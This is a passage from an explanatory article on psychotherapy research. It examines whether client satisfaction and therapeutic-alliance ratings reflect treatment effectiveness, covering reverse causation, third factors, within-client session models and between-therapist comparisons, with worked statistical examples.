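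Immediately after the visit, satisfaction depended on communication. Patients were more likely to be fully satisfied if the doctor had explained the likely cause of the symptom and how long it would last. At two weeks and three months, satisfaction depended more on whether the symptom had improved and whether the patient needed further visits. Unmet expectations lowered satisfaction at all three points. These were medical patients rather than therapy clients, but therapy clients' early ratings probably also reflect communication more than their later ratings do.

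Later satisfaction ratings don't always track symptom change more closely. Aarons and colleagues waited two years and found almost no relation. Ueland and colleagues cite follow-ups of young people with anorexia, each with fewer than 35 participants, in which satisfaction years later had no clear relation to recovery. They also cite a three-year follow-up of 469 adults with eating disorders in which less satisfied patients had more symptoms. After several years, people may have forgotten much of the treatment or had other treatments.

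There is little evidence on satisfaction with single sessions. *A Systematic Review of Therapeutic Process Factors in Mental Health Treatment*, which covers therapy for autistic young people, found that satisfaction was the most commonly reported aspect of the process. In four of the studies, participants rated every session. But most studies used satisfaction only to show that the treatment was acceptable, and just two related it to mental health outcomes.

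*Helping Opioid Use Disorder and PTSD with Exposure (HOPE)* (Saraiya, Singal and colleagues, 2025) tracked client satisfaction over a 10-to-12-session therapy for people with both opioid addiction and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Satisfaction rose while PTSD symptoms fell, but opioid use did not change significantly. With only six clients and no comparison group, the study provides very little evidence about whether better-rated sessions do more good. Satisfaction and symptoms will correlate if both change steadily over the same weeks, even if neither affects the other.

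Ratings of the clinician may be even less informative than ratings of the treatment's results. *Examining the Impact of Patient-Reported Hope for Improvement and Patient Satisfaction* reports that about 79% of patients in a depression treatment given in successive stages were initially satisfied with their clinician, but that these ratings did not predict who would recover.

### Final state or change

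In the earlier example, Ben's PHQ-9 score fell from 20 to 10 and Carla's from 10 to 5. Carla should be more satisfied if clients judge a service by how they feel at the end, but Ben should be if they judge it by how much they have improved.

The distinction can make a real link look weak. Suppose satisfaction depends only on the final state, and correlates $r_F$ with it. Suppose also that intake and final scores are equally spread out and correlate $\rho$ with each other. The correlation between satisfaction and change is then

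$$r_C = r_F\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

If intake and final symptoms correlate at $\rho = .5$, a correlation of .50 between satisfaction and final state appears as only .25 between satisfaction and change. Under the same assumption, intake severity would correlate −.25 with satisfaction, because people who start with worse symptoms tend to finish with worse ones.

Some evidence suggests that patients do judge by their final state. Jackson and colleagues describe a study by Kane and colleagues of people six months after gallbladder surgery. Final health predicted satisfaction better than change in health did, but neither explained more than 8% of the variance. In the 2023 Trondheim study, satisfaction also correlated more strongly with final functioning (.53) than with symptom change (.46), but these were measured with different questionnaires, so the two correlations aren't strictly comparable.

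However, a correlation of .46 is too high if patients judge only by their final symptoms. If $\rho = .5$, the formula would require a correlation of about .91 between satisfaction and final symptoms. Those patients presumably gave some weight to how much they had changed. *Process evaluation of Prompt Mental Health Care (PMHC)* also suggests this, reporting that neither depression nor anxiety scores at intake predicted satisfaction in a Norwegian primary care service. The distinction between final state and change can't explain Pekarik and Wolff's null result, because they tested both and found that neither was related to satisfaction.

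### When nearly everyone is satisfied

Satisfaction scores cluster near the top of the scale, which makes it hard to distinguish between clients. In the 2022 Trondheim sample, the most common CSQ-8 score was the maximum of 32, reported by 10% of patients. Pedersen and colleagues cite 13% in a Dutch sample and 20% in a Spanish one. On the four-item version, 14.5% reached the maximum. Researchers commonly treat 15% as a sign of a *ceiling effect*, in which too many people have the highest possible score.

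A ceiling does less damage to the correlation than one might expect. If satisfaction is normally distributed underneath, and the questionnaire gives the top share $p$ of clients the same score, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r\,\frac{1-p}{s}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the capped scores, with the uncapped standard deviation set to 1. When 20% of clients reach the maximum, $s$ is .83, and a correlation of .40 falls only to .38. Even if half of them reached it, the correlation would still be .34. So a ceiling of the size in these samples could not turn a substantial link into a null result.

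A more serious problem is that some samples include hardly any dissatisfied clients. *Effectiveness of cognitive behavioral therapy*, an evaluation of therapy by trainees at a university clinic, had CSQ-8 scores from 25 clients. They averaged 29.1 out of 32, with a standard deviation of 2.7, compared with 6.1 in Trondheim. If the relation between satisfaction and improvement followed the same straight line at both clinics, a correlation of .36 in Trondheim would fall to about .17 at the university clinic, only because its clients' satisfaction scores varied less.

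Dissatisfied clients may be missing because they dropped out or didn't return the questionnaire. Pedersen and colleagues raise this possibility for their own results, since the 2022 sample included only people who had answered at the end of treatment. As with alliance ratings, the true correlation would be higher if the missing clients were both dissatisfied and unwell, but could be lower if they left because they felt better.

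How a clinic collects the ratings also matters. Hasler and colleagues telephoned 41 of the people who had not returned their questionnaire, and these people reported higher satisfaction than those who had answered on paper. This is probably because people are reluctant to criticize a clinic to someone who is calling about it, though the nonrespondents may really have been more satisfied. Hasler and colleagues left the telephone answers out of their analysis because they considered satisfaction scores from interviews and questionnaires not comparable. Patients may also hold back if they think their therapist will see the answers. Evidence on this is mixed. A study of 100 people found that anonymity affected satisfaction scores, but a study of 1,397 people in treatment for substance abuse found that it didn't.

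### Help that people valued but that did not work

The evidence so far concerns whether satisfied clients improve more than dissatisfied ones within the same service. Someone choosing between two services needs to know whether the one people prefer is also more effective, and answering that requires a comparison group.

*Implications for Evaluators from the Fort Bragg Evaluation* (Bickman, 1996) describes an $80 million project that tested whether coordinated mental health services for the children of US military families would be more cost-effective than the usual fragmented ones. Families in the coordinated system were more satisfied with the intake assessment and outpatient care, but satisfaction with residential care differed less between the systems. The evaluators followed 984 children aged 5 to 17, who improved under both systems. Where mental health outcomes differed, children at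 the comparison site did better about as often as those in the coordinated system, which also cost more.

Families were not randomly assigned to the two systems, so the children may have differed from the start. Critics also pointed out that the comparison families had an unusually broad range of services available. The null result therefore doesn't show that treatment was useless. But children in the system that parents preferred showed no overall advantage in mental health.

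The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, an older experiment in Massachusetts, used random assignment. In the late 1930s, researchers matched boys into pairs and tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would receive help. Counselors visited those boys about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. The counselors tutored the boys, took them on trips, encouraged them to go to summer camp and advised their families. The control boys received no special services. After cuts during the Second World War, 253 pairs remained.

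*A thirty-year follow-up of treatment effects* (McCord, 1978) traced more than 500 of the men three decades after the program ended. Two-thirds of the treated men who responded thought the program had been helpful (McCord, 1990, *Crime in Moral and Social Contexts*). Yet the treated men had done worse than the controls on measures of crime, death, disease, occupational status and job satisfaction. Overall, 42% of the treated men had an undesirable outcome, compared with 32% of the controls (McCord, 1981, *Consideration of Some Effects of a Counseling Program*).

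The evidence that the program did not help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. Two earlier follow-ups had found no effect on crime. *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*, which followed the participants for 72 years after the intervention, found no difference in age at death or cause of death. None of the follow-ups found a benefit, yet two-thirds of the men who answered said the program had helped them.

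*Randomised controlled trial of midwife led debriefing to reduce maternal depression* (Small, Lumley and colleagues, 2000) measured satisfaction in two ways, with very different results. The trial, in Melbourne, recruited 1,041 women who had given birth by caesarean section or with forceps or vacuum extraction. Half were offered a debriefing, a conversation of up to an hour with an experienced midwife about the birth and any concerns they had. The others received standard care. Six months later, 88% of the women returned a questionnaire.

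| Result at six months | Debriefing | Standard care |
|---|---|---|
| Rated the debriefing helpful or very helpful | 94% | (not asked) |
| Very happy with hospital care overall | 29% | 28% |
| Scored as probably depressed | 17% | 14% |
| Reported that depression had been a problem since the birth | 28% | 22% |
| Emotional role functioning (0 to 100, higher is better) | 73.3 | 79.0 |

The groups differed to a statistically significant degree only in emotional role functioning, which is how far emotional problems interfere with work and daily activities. The trial can't rule out a slight reduction in depression, but the most favorable result within the 95% confidence interval is a fall from 14% to about 13%, and Small and colleagues had hoped for a reduction of a third. The possible harm did not last either. In *Midwife-led debriefing after operative birth*, Small, Lumley and Toomey (2006)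 heard from about half the women four to six years later and found no significant difference between the groups.

Nearly all of the debriefed women would have said yes if asked whether the session had helped. The general question about hospital care, which both groups answered, was a better indication because it showed no difference between them. A satisfaction rating is more informative when a clinic can compare it with ratings from people who didn't get the service, though even this comparison can mislead, as it did at Fort Bragg.

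These results are less paradoxical than they look. A client can compare life after treatment with life before it, but can't observe how life would have gone without the treatment. In symbols, client $i$'s improvement is

$$C_i = \tau_i + N_i$$

where $\tau_i$ is the effect of the treatment and $N_i$ is the improvement that would have happened anyway. If the treatment does nothing, $\tau_i$ is zero for everyone, but $N_i$ still varies. The clients who recover on their own may credit the treatment and give it a high rating. Satisfaction could then correlate .46 with improvement at a clinic whose treatment had no effect at all. The women in Melbourne may also have valued the conversation for its own sake. Being listened to after a difficult birth is worth something even if it doesn't prevent depression.

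### Are symptoms the right standard?

Clients can also be dissatisfied with therapy even when their symptoms improve. *When 'good outcome' does not correspond to 'good therapy'* (De Smet, Von Below and colleagues, 2021) describes four clients from a Belgian trial and a Swedish study whose symptoms had clearly decreased but who were disappointed with their therapy. The researchers selected these cases for that contrast, so the cases can't show how common it is, but they do show that a client with a good symptom score can still consider the therapy a failure.

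Some researchers conclude that when satisfaction ratings and symptom scores conflict, the symptom scale may be wrong. The best case for this comes from *No Change?* (De Smet, Meganck and colleagues, 2019), which is based on interviews with 19 patients in the same Belgian trial whose Beck Depression Inventory scores had shown no reliable change. Most had completed about 20 sessions of cognitive behavioral or psychodynamic therapy. De Smet and colleagues concluded that "no change" on the questionnaire was really a partial change. Patients described more stability, more personal strength and a better understanding of themselves, but they also felt stuck because they knew what they wanted to change and could not do it.

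Part of this discrepancy comes from the way researchers define reliable change. The threshold is roughly

$$1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho_x)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $\rho_x$ is the reliability of the questionnaire. For the Dutch version of the Beck inventory, it comes to 9.6 points. A patient who went from 30 to 21, which is from severe to moderate depression, would count as unchanged. The rule guards against mistaking noise for improvement, but it also hides smaller improvements that may be real.

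The objection also applies beyond these 19 people. Ueland and colleagues found that improvement in daily functioning predicted satisfaction better than improvement in eating disorder symptoms did, and Hasler and colleagues found that satisfaction was linked to changes in patients' relationships. A clinic that measures only symptoms would miss some of what its clients are pleased about. De Smet and colleagues also report that clients tend to be more critical of therapy in interviews than questionnaire studies would suggest, so politeness alone probably doesn't explain the benefits clients describe.

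Even so, satisfaction is probably not the better measure of whether therapy worked. De Smet and colleagues cite a study by Werbart and colleagues in which only 3 of 20 patients who had not improved or had gotten worse were clearly dissatisfied. *The Difficult Task of Assessing and Interpreting Treatment Deterioration* cites research in which clients who had deteriorated were as likely to be satisfied as those who had improved. Some of those clients may have gained insight that their questionnaires missed, but it's unlikely that nearly all of them gained enough to make up for getting worse.

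Narrow symptom scales can't explain the results of the controlled studies either. The outcomes in Massachusetts included criminal convictions, illness and early death, and those in Melbourne included a general health questionnaire that covered physical and social functioning as well as mood. The men or the women may have gained something important that these measures missed, but nobody has shown what it was.

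The better response to the objection is to measure more outcomes, such as functioning and relationships, before and after treatment. Ueland and colleagues did this for functioning, which helped predict satisfaction. But their model, which included changes in symptoms and functioning as well as age, gender, diagnosis and treatment setting, left 82% of the variance in overall satisfaction unexplained.

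## Checking whether improvement produces the rating

A correlation between alliance ratings and outcome has three possible explanations. A good alliance may help clients improve. Improvement may raise the rating, because people who feel better think more highly of their therapist (reverse causation). Or a third factor may cause both. For example, clients with milder problems or higher hopes may find it easier to get along with a therapist and to recover. All three explanations can be partly true. Early ratings often predict later improvement, even after researchers adjust for earlier improvement, but improvement also seems to raise later ratings. When researchers compare each client with themselves from session to session, the link between the alliance and later symptoms is very small.

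### Improvement that came before the rating

Feeley, DeRubeis and Gelfand (1999), in *The Temporal Relation of Adherence and Alliance to Symptom Change*, list three things a researcher must show before claiming that the alliance causes improvement: the two are correlated, no third factor explains the correlation, and the alliance comes before the improvement. They complain that researchers often ignore the timing, although checking it doesn't require an experiment.

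A common design measures the alliance partway through treatment and correlates it with change from intake to the end. By then, much of the change has already happened. In Feeley and colleagues' study, depressed clients improved by 18.2 points on the Beck Depression Inventory over 12 weeks, and 14.8 of those points (81%) had come by weeks 7 to 9. If a rating from those weeks correlates with total improvement, it is correlating mostly with improvement that came before it. Klein, Schwartz and colleagues (2003), in *Therapeutic Alliance in Depression Treatment*, add that early improvement may strengthen the client's bond with the therapist, which would raise the correlation further.

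The timing of measurements can change a study's conclusion. In 1996, Castonguay and colleagues measured the alliance in one of sessions 4 to 7, used the final depression score as the outcome, and found that a better alliance went with a better outcome. Feeley and colleagues later analyzed the same group of clients, but they measured the alliance in session 2, counted only the change after that session, and found no such link.

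An alliance rating averaged over the whole treatment can still reflect improvement, because the average includes ratings made after the client improved. Grass, Rosner and colleagues (2025), in *Therapeutic alliance during trauma focused treatment in adolescent and young adult patients*, used such an average for 39 young people with PTSD. Those with higher averages improved more. But the questionnaire was a version of the original Helping Alliance Questionnaire, with an item on feeling better lately, so the result does little to show whether the alliance led to improvement or improvement raised the ratings.

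*Associations between treatment credibility, patient expectancies, working alliance and symptom trajectory* (Axelsson and Hedman‐Lagerlöf, 2025) shows that late ratings can be misleading predictors. The study included 204 adults in cognitive behavioral therapy for health anxiety, an excessive fear of having a serious disease. Clients rated the alliance and how credible and promising the treatment seemed. Ratings from week 8 correlated more strongly with total improvement (.33 to .41) than ratings from week 2 did (.17 to .29). However, the week 8 ratings were more closely related to improvement before week 8 than to improvement after it, while the week 2 ratings predicted later improvement.

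### The dispute over early ratings

To check whether improvement produces the rating, researchers usually divide each client's improvement into the parts before and after the rated session, then correlate the rating with each part. DeRubeis and Feeley did this in 1990 with depressed outpatients in cognitive therapy. The alliance in session 2 did not predict later improvement, but clients who had already improved had better alliances later in treatment. This suggested that the alliance was a result of getting better.

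Feeley and colleagues repeated the study with 25 clients. Trained students rated the alliance from recordings without knowing which session they were hearing or how the client had done. The alliance in session 2 correlated −.27 with later improvement, so clients with better alliances improved slightly less, though this could be chance. Earlier improvement correlated .39 with the alliance in weeks 7 to 9, just short of statistical significance, and only .15 with the alliance in weeks 10 to 12. The best predictor of later improvement was how much the therapist used the concrete, problem-focused methods of cognitive therapy in session 2 (.39).

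With 25 clients, the study can't settle much. It would miss a true correlation of .22 about four times in five, and reducing that to one time in five would take about 160 clients. The 95% confidence interval around −.27 runs from roughly −.60 to .14, which counts against a substantial early link at that clinic. But the interval around .39 runs from roughly −.02 to .69, so the case for reverse causation isn't firm.

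Small samples are also a problem in Gaston, Marmar and colleagues (1991), *Alliance Prediction of Outcome Beyond in-Treatment Symptomatic Change*, an early study of depressed older adults. The study predicted final depression first from intake depression, then from the change so far, and then from the alliance. Within single treatments, the alliance accounted for 19% to 32% of the variance at session 5 and 36% to 57% at session 15. These shares are implausibly large compared with the 5% that early ratings usually account for. In a group of 20 clients, two predictors unrelated to outcome would account for about 10% of the variance by chance, and Gaston and colleagues call their findings tentative.

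Barber and colleagues (2000), in *Alliance predicts patients' outcome beyond in-treatment change in symptoms*, reached a different conclusion from DeRubeis and Feeley. Their 86 clients had generalized anxiety, chronic depression or a personality disorder, and received a psychodynamic therapy. The alliance at sessions 5 and 10 was related to earlier improvement in depression, which is consistent with reverse causation. But the alliance at sessions 2, 5 and 10 also predicted later improvement when the analysis adjusted for earlier improvement. The session 2 result is especially hard to attribute to reverse causation, because the alliance then was not related to how much clients had already improved.

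The largest of these early studies, by Klein and colleagues, supports Barber and colleagues. Its 367 clients received a form of cognitive behavioral therapy for chronic depression, some with medication as well. Early alliance predicted later improvement after adjustment for earlier improvement and for eight client characteristics that might affect recovery. Neither early symptoms nor early changes in symptoms predicted the later alliance. The type of therapy therefore probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Sample size, who rated the alliance, and when they rated it are more likely reasons.

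Researchers of cognitive therapy have continued to doubt that the alliance contributes much to improvement. Flückiger and colleagues list Strunk, Brotman and DeRubeis (2010), who used observers' ratings of the alliance, among those who emphasize specific tasks, such as homework, as the source of early improvement. The evidence for techniques is also mixed. *The Temporal Associations of Therapeutic Alliance and Manual Adherence* covers 98 depressed adults in cognitive behavioral therapy. How closely therapists said they had followed the treatment manual was unrelated to earlier or later improvement.

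The same study used the original Helping Alliance Questionnaire and scored its two parts separately. Items on the relationship with the therapist were not significantly related to earlier or later improvement. Clients' ratings of how much the treatment helped, made at the end of treatment, correlated .30 with earlier improvement. Observers rated the depression, so shared-rater bias can't easily explain the difference. Improvement may therefore raise alliance scores partly because some items ask whether the treatment helped, and clients who have improved can agree with those items without necessarily feeling closer to the therapist.

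### Severity, hopes and other third factors

Splitting improvement at the rated session doesn't rule out a third factor. A hopeful client may rate session 2 highly and go on to recover, without either one causing the other. If $A$ is the alliance rating, $O$ the outcome and $C$ the third factor, the correlation between $A$ and $O$ after adjustment for $C$ is

$$r_{AO\cdot C} = \frac{r_{AO} - r_{AC}\,r_{CO}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AC}^2)(1-r_{CO}^2)}}$$

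A single factor could fully explain an early correlation of .22 only if the product of its correlations with alliance and outcome, $r_{AC}\,r_{CO}$, were .22. A factor equally related to both would need to correlate .47 with each. The Session Rating Scale correlates about that strongly with another alliance questionnaire, so the factor would have to be unusually strongly related to both alliance and outcome.

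Treatment credibility is one possible confounder of the correlation between alliance and outcome. Axelsson and Hedman-Lagerlöf cite a review of 27 studies that found a correlation of only .15 between credibility and outcome. Even if credibility correlated .60 with the alliance, adjusting for it would lower the alliance-outcome correlation only from .22 to .16.

Early improvement is a stronger candidate. Flückiger and colleagues cite a correlation of .40 between early response to treatment and final outcome, so early improvement could explain the whole link if it correlated .55 with the early alliance rating. None of the early studies found a correlation that high. But several weaker factors could together explain the link, and adjusting for a factor that a questionnaire measures badly removes only part of its influence.

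*Assessing the Alliance–Outcome Association Adjusted for Patient Characteristics and Treatment Processes* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2020) covers 60 samples, with 6,061 participants, in which researchers had measured possible third factors. The researchers had adjusted for patients' characteristics at intake in 35 samples, for other aspects of the treatment, such as the therapist's competence, in 13, and for both in 24, with some samples counted more than once. The average correlations between alliance and outcome ranged from .23 to .31 with or without the adjustments.

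This is good evidence against the simplest version of the third-factor explanation, in which easy clients get along with their therapists and recover anyway. It doesn't rule out factors that nobody measured. It is weaker evidence against reverse causation, since adjusting for severity at intake or for the therapist's competence doesn't account for improvement that came before the rating.

### Comparing a client's sessions with one another

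Within-client comparisons, like the earlier one of Nora's six sessions, remove the influence of lasting third factors such as a hopeful temperament. They can also test whether symptoms affect the alliance as well as whether the alliance affects symptoms, because clients usually report their symptoms at the start of a session and rate the alliance at the end.

The first step, as before, is to subtract each client's own average, which researchers call *centering*. Let $a_{it}$ be client $i$'s centered alliance rating after session $t$, and $s_{it}$ the client's centered symptom score before it. The next step is to predict the symptoms before the following session:

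$$s_{i,t+1} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 a_{it} + \beta_2 s_{it} + u_i + e_{i,t+1}$$

The coefficient $\beta_1$ measures the link between the rating and later symptoms, and is negative if symptoms are lower after well-rated sessions. The coefficient $\beta_2$ measures how much symptoms carry over from one week to the next, $\beta_0$ is the overall intercept, $u_i$ lets the intercept differ between clients, and $e_{i,t+1}$ is everything else that affected symptoms in week $t+1$.

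Including the earlier symptoms is meant to deal with reverse causation. Suppose Nora arrives in a good mood, rates the session kindly because of it, and is still in a good mood a week later. The rating would seem to have predicted the good week if the model left out the $\beta_2$ term, but when the term is included, only change that her earlier symptoms don't predict can be attributed to the rating.

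We can apply the equation to Nora's records from the earlier example, since her PHQ-9 score a week after one session is also her score before the next one. The numbers below are differences from her average. Session 1 is missing because she has no score from before it.

| Session | Symptoms before | Rating after | Symptoms a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | +1 | −5 | +2 |
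| 4 | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| 5 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 6 | +1 | +5 | −2 |

The equation that fits these five rows best is

$$s_{t+1} = 0.57 - 0.37\,a_t - 0.37\,s_t$$

For session 3, the model predicts a score 0.57 + 1.85 − 0.37 = 2.05 points above average, and Nora's actual score was 2 points above average. If she rates a session one point higher, her expected PHQ-9 score a week later is 0.37 points lower, given how she felt when she arrived.

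To test the opposite direction, swap the roles and predict each rating from the symptoms before that session and the rating of the previous session:

$$a_{it} = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 s_{it} + \gamma_2 a_{i,t-1} + v_i + d_{it}$$

For Nora, $\gamma_1$ is −0.14, so one extra point on the PHQ-9 lowers her expected rating by only 0.14 points on a 40-point scale. Her symptoms hardly affect her ratings. A real study would usually also divide each client's scores by that client's own standard deviation, to make studies with different questionnaires comparable.

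### What the session-to-session studies found

The main evidence comes from a 2020 analysis by Flückiger and colleagues of 17 datasets covering 5,350 clients. They contacted the researchers behind 22 studies, who either shared their data or ran the same code on it. The analysis covered sessions 1 to 7, with about five sessions per client.

The link from the alliance to symptoms at the next session ($\beta_1$) was −.065, with a 95% confidence interval of −.092 to −.038. When a client rated the alliance one standard deviation above their own average, their symptoms at the next session were on average .065 standard deviations below their own average. For someone whose symptoms vary as much as Nora's, this difference is a tenth of a point on the PHQ-9. The link from symptoms before a session to the alliance after it ($\gamma_1$) was −.148 (−.215 to −.081), so clients who arrived feeling worse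 than usual rated the alliance lower than usual.

Reverse causation may appear more than twice as strong only because it was measured over a shorter interval. Symptoms were usually measured about 50 minutes before alliance, while alliance was measured about a week before the next symptom rating, and most influences fade with time. An influence that started at −.148 and halved every six days would be about −.066 after a week. Flückiger and colleagues also describe a study by Weiss, Kivity and Huppert in which clients with panic disorder rated the alliance before and after each session. Ratings rose during sessions and fell between them, so some of what a client reports at the end of a session may be gone within days.

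*Reciprocal Dynamics of Therapeutic Alliance and Depressive Symptoms* (Diehm, Kunz and colleagues, 2025), a newer study, used equal intervals. Its 164 inpatients, with mostly chronic depression, completed both questionnaires every week for 10 weeks. The link from the alliance to depression a week later was −.12, and the reverse link was −.09. The confidence intervals overlap almost completely, so neither direction was clearly stronger. The hospital had told patients that their therapists would not see the ratings, which should have made the answers more honest.

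Flückiger and colleagues describe the two links as an upward spiral, in which a better alliance reduces symptoms and lower symptoms improve the alliance further. By their estimates, the spiral is extremely weak. A rating one standard deviation above usual would lower symptoms by .065 standard deviations, which would raise the next rating by .065 × .148, or about .01 standard deviations. Measurement error makes both coefficients too small, so the real spiral is probably somewhat stronger, but most of the initial increase would still disappear after one cycle.

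The link from alliance to later symptoms also varied between clients. It was about −.09 for clients whose average alliance was one standard deviation above the mean and about −.04 for those one standard deviation below it. The link was also weaker among clients with more severe symptoms, but other research has found that it grows with severity, so the question isn't settled.

### The technical objections

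**Short series.** Centering works well with 50 sessions but less well with five. A client's differences from their own average must add up to zero, so one high score forces the others down. If a client's scores were pure noise, with no carry-over at all, any two of the $T$ differences would have an expected correlation of

$$-\frac{1}{T-1}$$

which is −.25 for five sessions. This is probably one reason why Nora's symptoms seem to carry over negatively (−0.37), as if a bad week led to a good one. In the 2020 analysis, the estimated carry-over was only .08 for symptoms and .04 for the alliance. Depression doesn't disappear and return at random every week, so the real carry-over was presumably much higher. Part of the shortfall may have another cause, because the model also allowed the errors of neighboring sessions to correlate, and this absorbs some of the carry-over.

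Centering can also distort the link between alliance and symptoms, because each client's average includes ratings from later sessions. Suppose a client improves after session 3 and rates every later session higher as a result. The higher ratings raise the client's average, so the session 3 rating falls below it, and the data look like a poor rating followed by an improvement. This hides a benefit of the alliance, but other patterns of carry-over could exaggerate one, so correcting the −.065 requires a different model.

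Dynamic panel models are one alternative. Instead of subtracting an average, one version subtracts the previous week's equation from this week's:

$$s_{i,t+1} - s_{it} = \beta_1(a_{it} - a_{i,t-1}) + \beta_2(s_{it} - s_{i,t-1}) + (e_{i,t+1} - e_{it})$$

The client's lasting characteristics, $u_i$, are the same in both weeks, so they cancel out. But the subtraction creates a new problem, because the chance event $e_{it}$ is also part of $s_{it}$ and may have affected the rating $a_{it}$. The model therefore predicts the changes on the right-hand side from older scores, such as $s_{i,t-1}$ and $a_{i,t-1}$, which the client gave before that event, and uses only the predicted part. This makes the estimates less precise, because old scores often predict new changes poorly.

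Falkenström and colleagues introduced such models to psychotherapy research in 2017. Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, cite work by the same group in which alliance improvements predicted lower symptoms at the next session after accounting for reverse causation. But Flückiger and colleagues write that there is no consensus on the best method.

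Hlynsson and colleagues tried to separate differences between clients from changes within them, but their model could not be identified with 86 clients and three phases of treatment. In the simpler model they used instead, a stronger alliance was linked to lower social anxiety in the next phase ($p = .037$), with no link in the opposite direction. Because this model mixes the two kinds of variation, the result is closer to a between-client association, and they note that it would not be significant after correction for multiple tests.

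In most therapies, alliance ratings rise over the weeks while symptoms fall. Centering leaves these trends in place, so higher ratings coincide with lower symptoms even if neither affects the other. *Reevaluating the Alliance–Outcome Relationship in the Early Sessions of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* checked for this problem in 191 depressed clients. In the main analysis, alliance and symptoms each predicted the other. After the researchers removed each client's trend, neither link was statistically significant. They concluded that the alliance plays at most a small role in cognitive behavioral therapy for depression.

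However, if trust builds slowly and relieves depression slowly, removing the trend also removes the effect. The sample was also too small for a null result to mean much. To detect a link of −.065 four times in five, a study needs nearly 1,900 pairs of successive sessions. That is about ten pairs from each of the 191 clients, more than the early sessions alone can provide. The result shows that the within-client link is fragile but doesn't show that it is false. The finding also applies to Diehm and colleagues' results, since their patients' alliance ratings rose and their depression fell over the 10 weeks.

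**Factors that change from week to week.** Comparing clients with themselves rules out temperament and childhood as explanations, but not a new medication, a reconciliation with a partner or a particularly useful exercise in session 3. The exercise might both lead the client to rate the session highly and relieve the symptoms, in which case the rating would predict the improvement without causing it. Dynamic panel models don't solve this problem. Flückiger and colleagues acknowledge that most of their studies did not record what happened between sessions.

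Clients supplied both the alliance ratings and the symptom scores in the 2020 analysis. Centering removes the effect of some clients' tendency to see everything in a good light, but a passing mood can still affect both questionnaires. This is a bigger worry for the link from symptoms to alliance, because clients fill in both forms on the same day. A mood would have to last a week to produce the link from alliance to later symptoms.

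A small study from the Philippines suggests that the concern is justified. Rilveria (2026), in *Whose alliance shapes whose appraisal?*, followed 54 clients and their therapists over eight to ten sessions. When clients rated the alliance higher than usual, they also rated the next session as better, and the same was true of therapists. But neither person's alliance rating significantly predicted the other's view of the next session or of the client's problems or progress. Each analysis used 208 to 283 pairs of sessions, so the study could easily have missed weak links of this kind. Diehm and colleagues cite more favorable evidence from a study of PTSD treatment, in which therapists' alliance ratings, but not clients', predicted lower symptoms afterward and rose after symptoms fell.

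### Trait-like and state-like alliance

Sigal Zilcha-Mano has proposed that the between-client and within-client associations concern different parts of the alliance. The *trait-like* part is the general ability to form good relationships that a client brings to therapy. In Diehm and colleagues' summary of her model, it makes change possible but does not drive it. The *state-like* part is the change in the alliance during therapy, which may itself be therapeutic. For example, a client who has never trusted anyone and comes to trust a therapist has learned something that could help in other relationships.

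The inpatient study fits this model very closely. When a client's alliance was stronger than usual for that client, their depression was lower a week later, but clients with generally stronger alliances were no less depressed than others. But the second finding conflicts with the hundreds of studies behind the overall correlation of .278, so it probably reflects this ward or this analysis more than therapy in general.

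Researchers usually estimate the trait-like part by the client's average rating and the state-like part by how far each rating differs from that average. These estimates are imperfect. Omar, who gives every session 39 or 40, may get along with everyone, or may be generous with questionnaires. He may also be a wary person whose therapist won his trust in the first session and kept it. The therapist would then have achieved the kind of change that Zilcha-Mano considers therapeutic, but it would appear only in Omar's average, which the within-client analysis leaves out.

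The −.065 measures only whether changes around a client's usual alliance level are followed by changes in symptoms within a week or so, so it doesn't limit how much the alliance could help overall. In the 191 clients above, most of the variation in alliance scores was between clients. If a good alliance helps mainly by being good from the start, within-client studies will miss most of the benefit. Between-client studies will include it, but mixed with the effects of every other difference between clients. Some of what looks like a client trait may also come from the therapist.

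## Comparing therapists instead of clients

A clinic manager may want to use ratings to decide which therapist to hire or send new clients to. Correlations across clients don't show which therapists get better results, because a therapist's average rating is a different quantity from one client's rating. Even with a pooled correlation of .278, therapists with high average ratings could get better results than their colleagues, the same results or worse ones.

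### Two correlations in one clinic

Suppose three therapists have three clients each, who fill in the Session Rating Scale early on and the PHQ-9 before and after treatment.

| Therapist | Clients' ratings (0–40) | Average rating | Same clients' improvement (PHQ-9 points) | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 28, 33, 35 | 32 | 6, 5, 10 | 7 |
| Sam | 31, 34, 37 | 34 | 4, 8, 6 | 6 |
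| Tessa | 32, 37, 39 | 36 | 4, 3, 8 | 5 |

Across all nine clients, ratings and improvement correlate at .25, close to the figure in the meta-analyses. The *between-therapist association*, which uses only each therapist's averages, is −1. The *within-therapist association*, which compares each client only with other clients of the same therapist, is .56. Perhaps Tessa is pleasant and asks little of her clients, while Ruth assigns hard exercises that some of hers resent. In both caseloads, the clients who get on best with their therapist still tend to improve most. A manager who sent everyone to Tessa because of the .25 correlation would be choosing the least effective of the three therapists.

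The overall correlation is a weighted sum of the other two:

$$r = \sqrt{p_x p_y}\; r_B + \sqrt{(1-p_x)(1-p_y)}\; r_W$$

Here $r_B$ is the between-therapist correlation, $r_W$ is the within-therapist correlation, and $p_x$ and $p_y$ are the shares of variance in ratings and outcomes, respectively, that lie between therapists. Both shares are usually small. In *Estimating Variability in Outcomes Attributable to Therapists*, Wampold and Brown (2005) estimated the share for outcomes at about 5% from data on 6,146 clients of roughly 581 therapists. *A relational perspective on the association between working alliance and treatment outcome* (2018), a study of Swedish primary care, reports a share of 7.1% for clients' alliance ratings.

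With those shares, the weight on $r_B$ is only .06, against .94 for $r_W$. An overall correlation of .278 could arise from $r_B = 1$ and $r_W = .23$, or from $r_B = -1$ and $r_W = .36$. So although the pooled figure draws on hundreds of studies, we can infer almost nothing from it about whether better-rated therapists get better results.

The choice of therapist still matters. If final PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of 6 points and therapists account for 5% of the variance, therapists' true averages have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. A difference of that size is small for one client, but it may affect hundreds of clients over a therapist's career.

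### Separating the therapist's average from the client's rating

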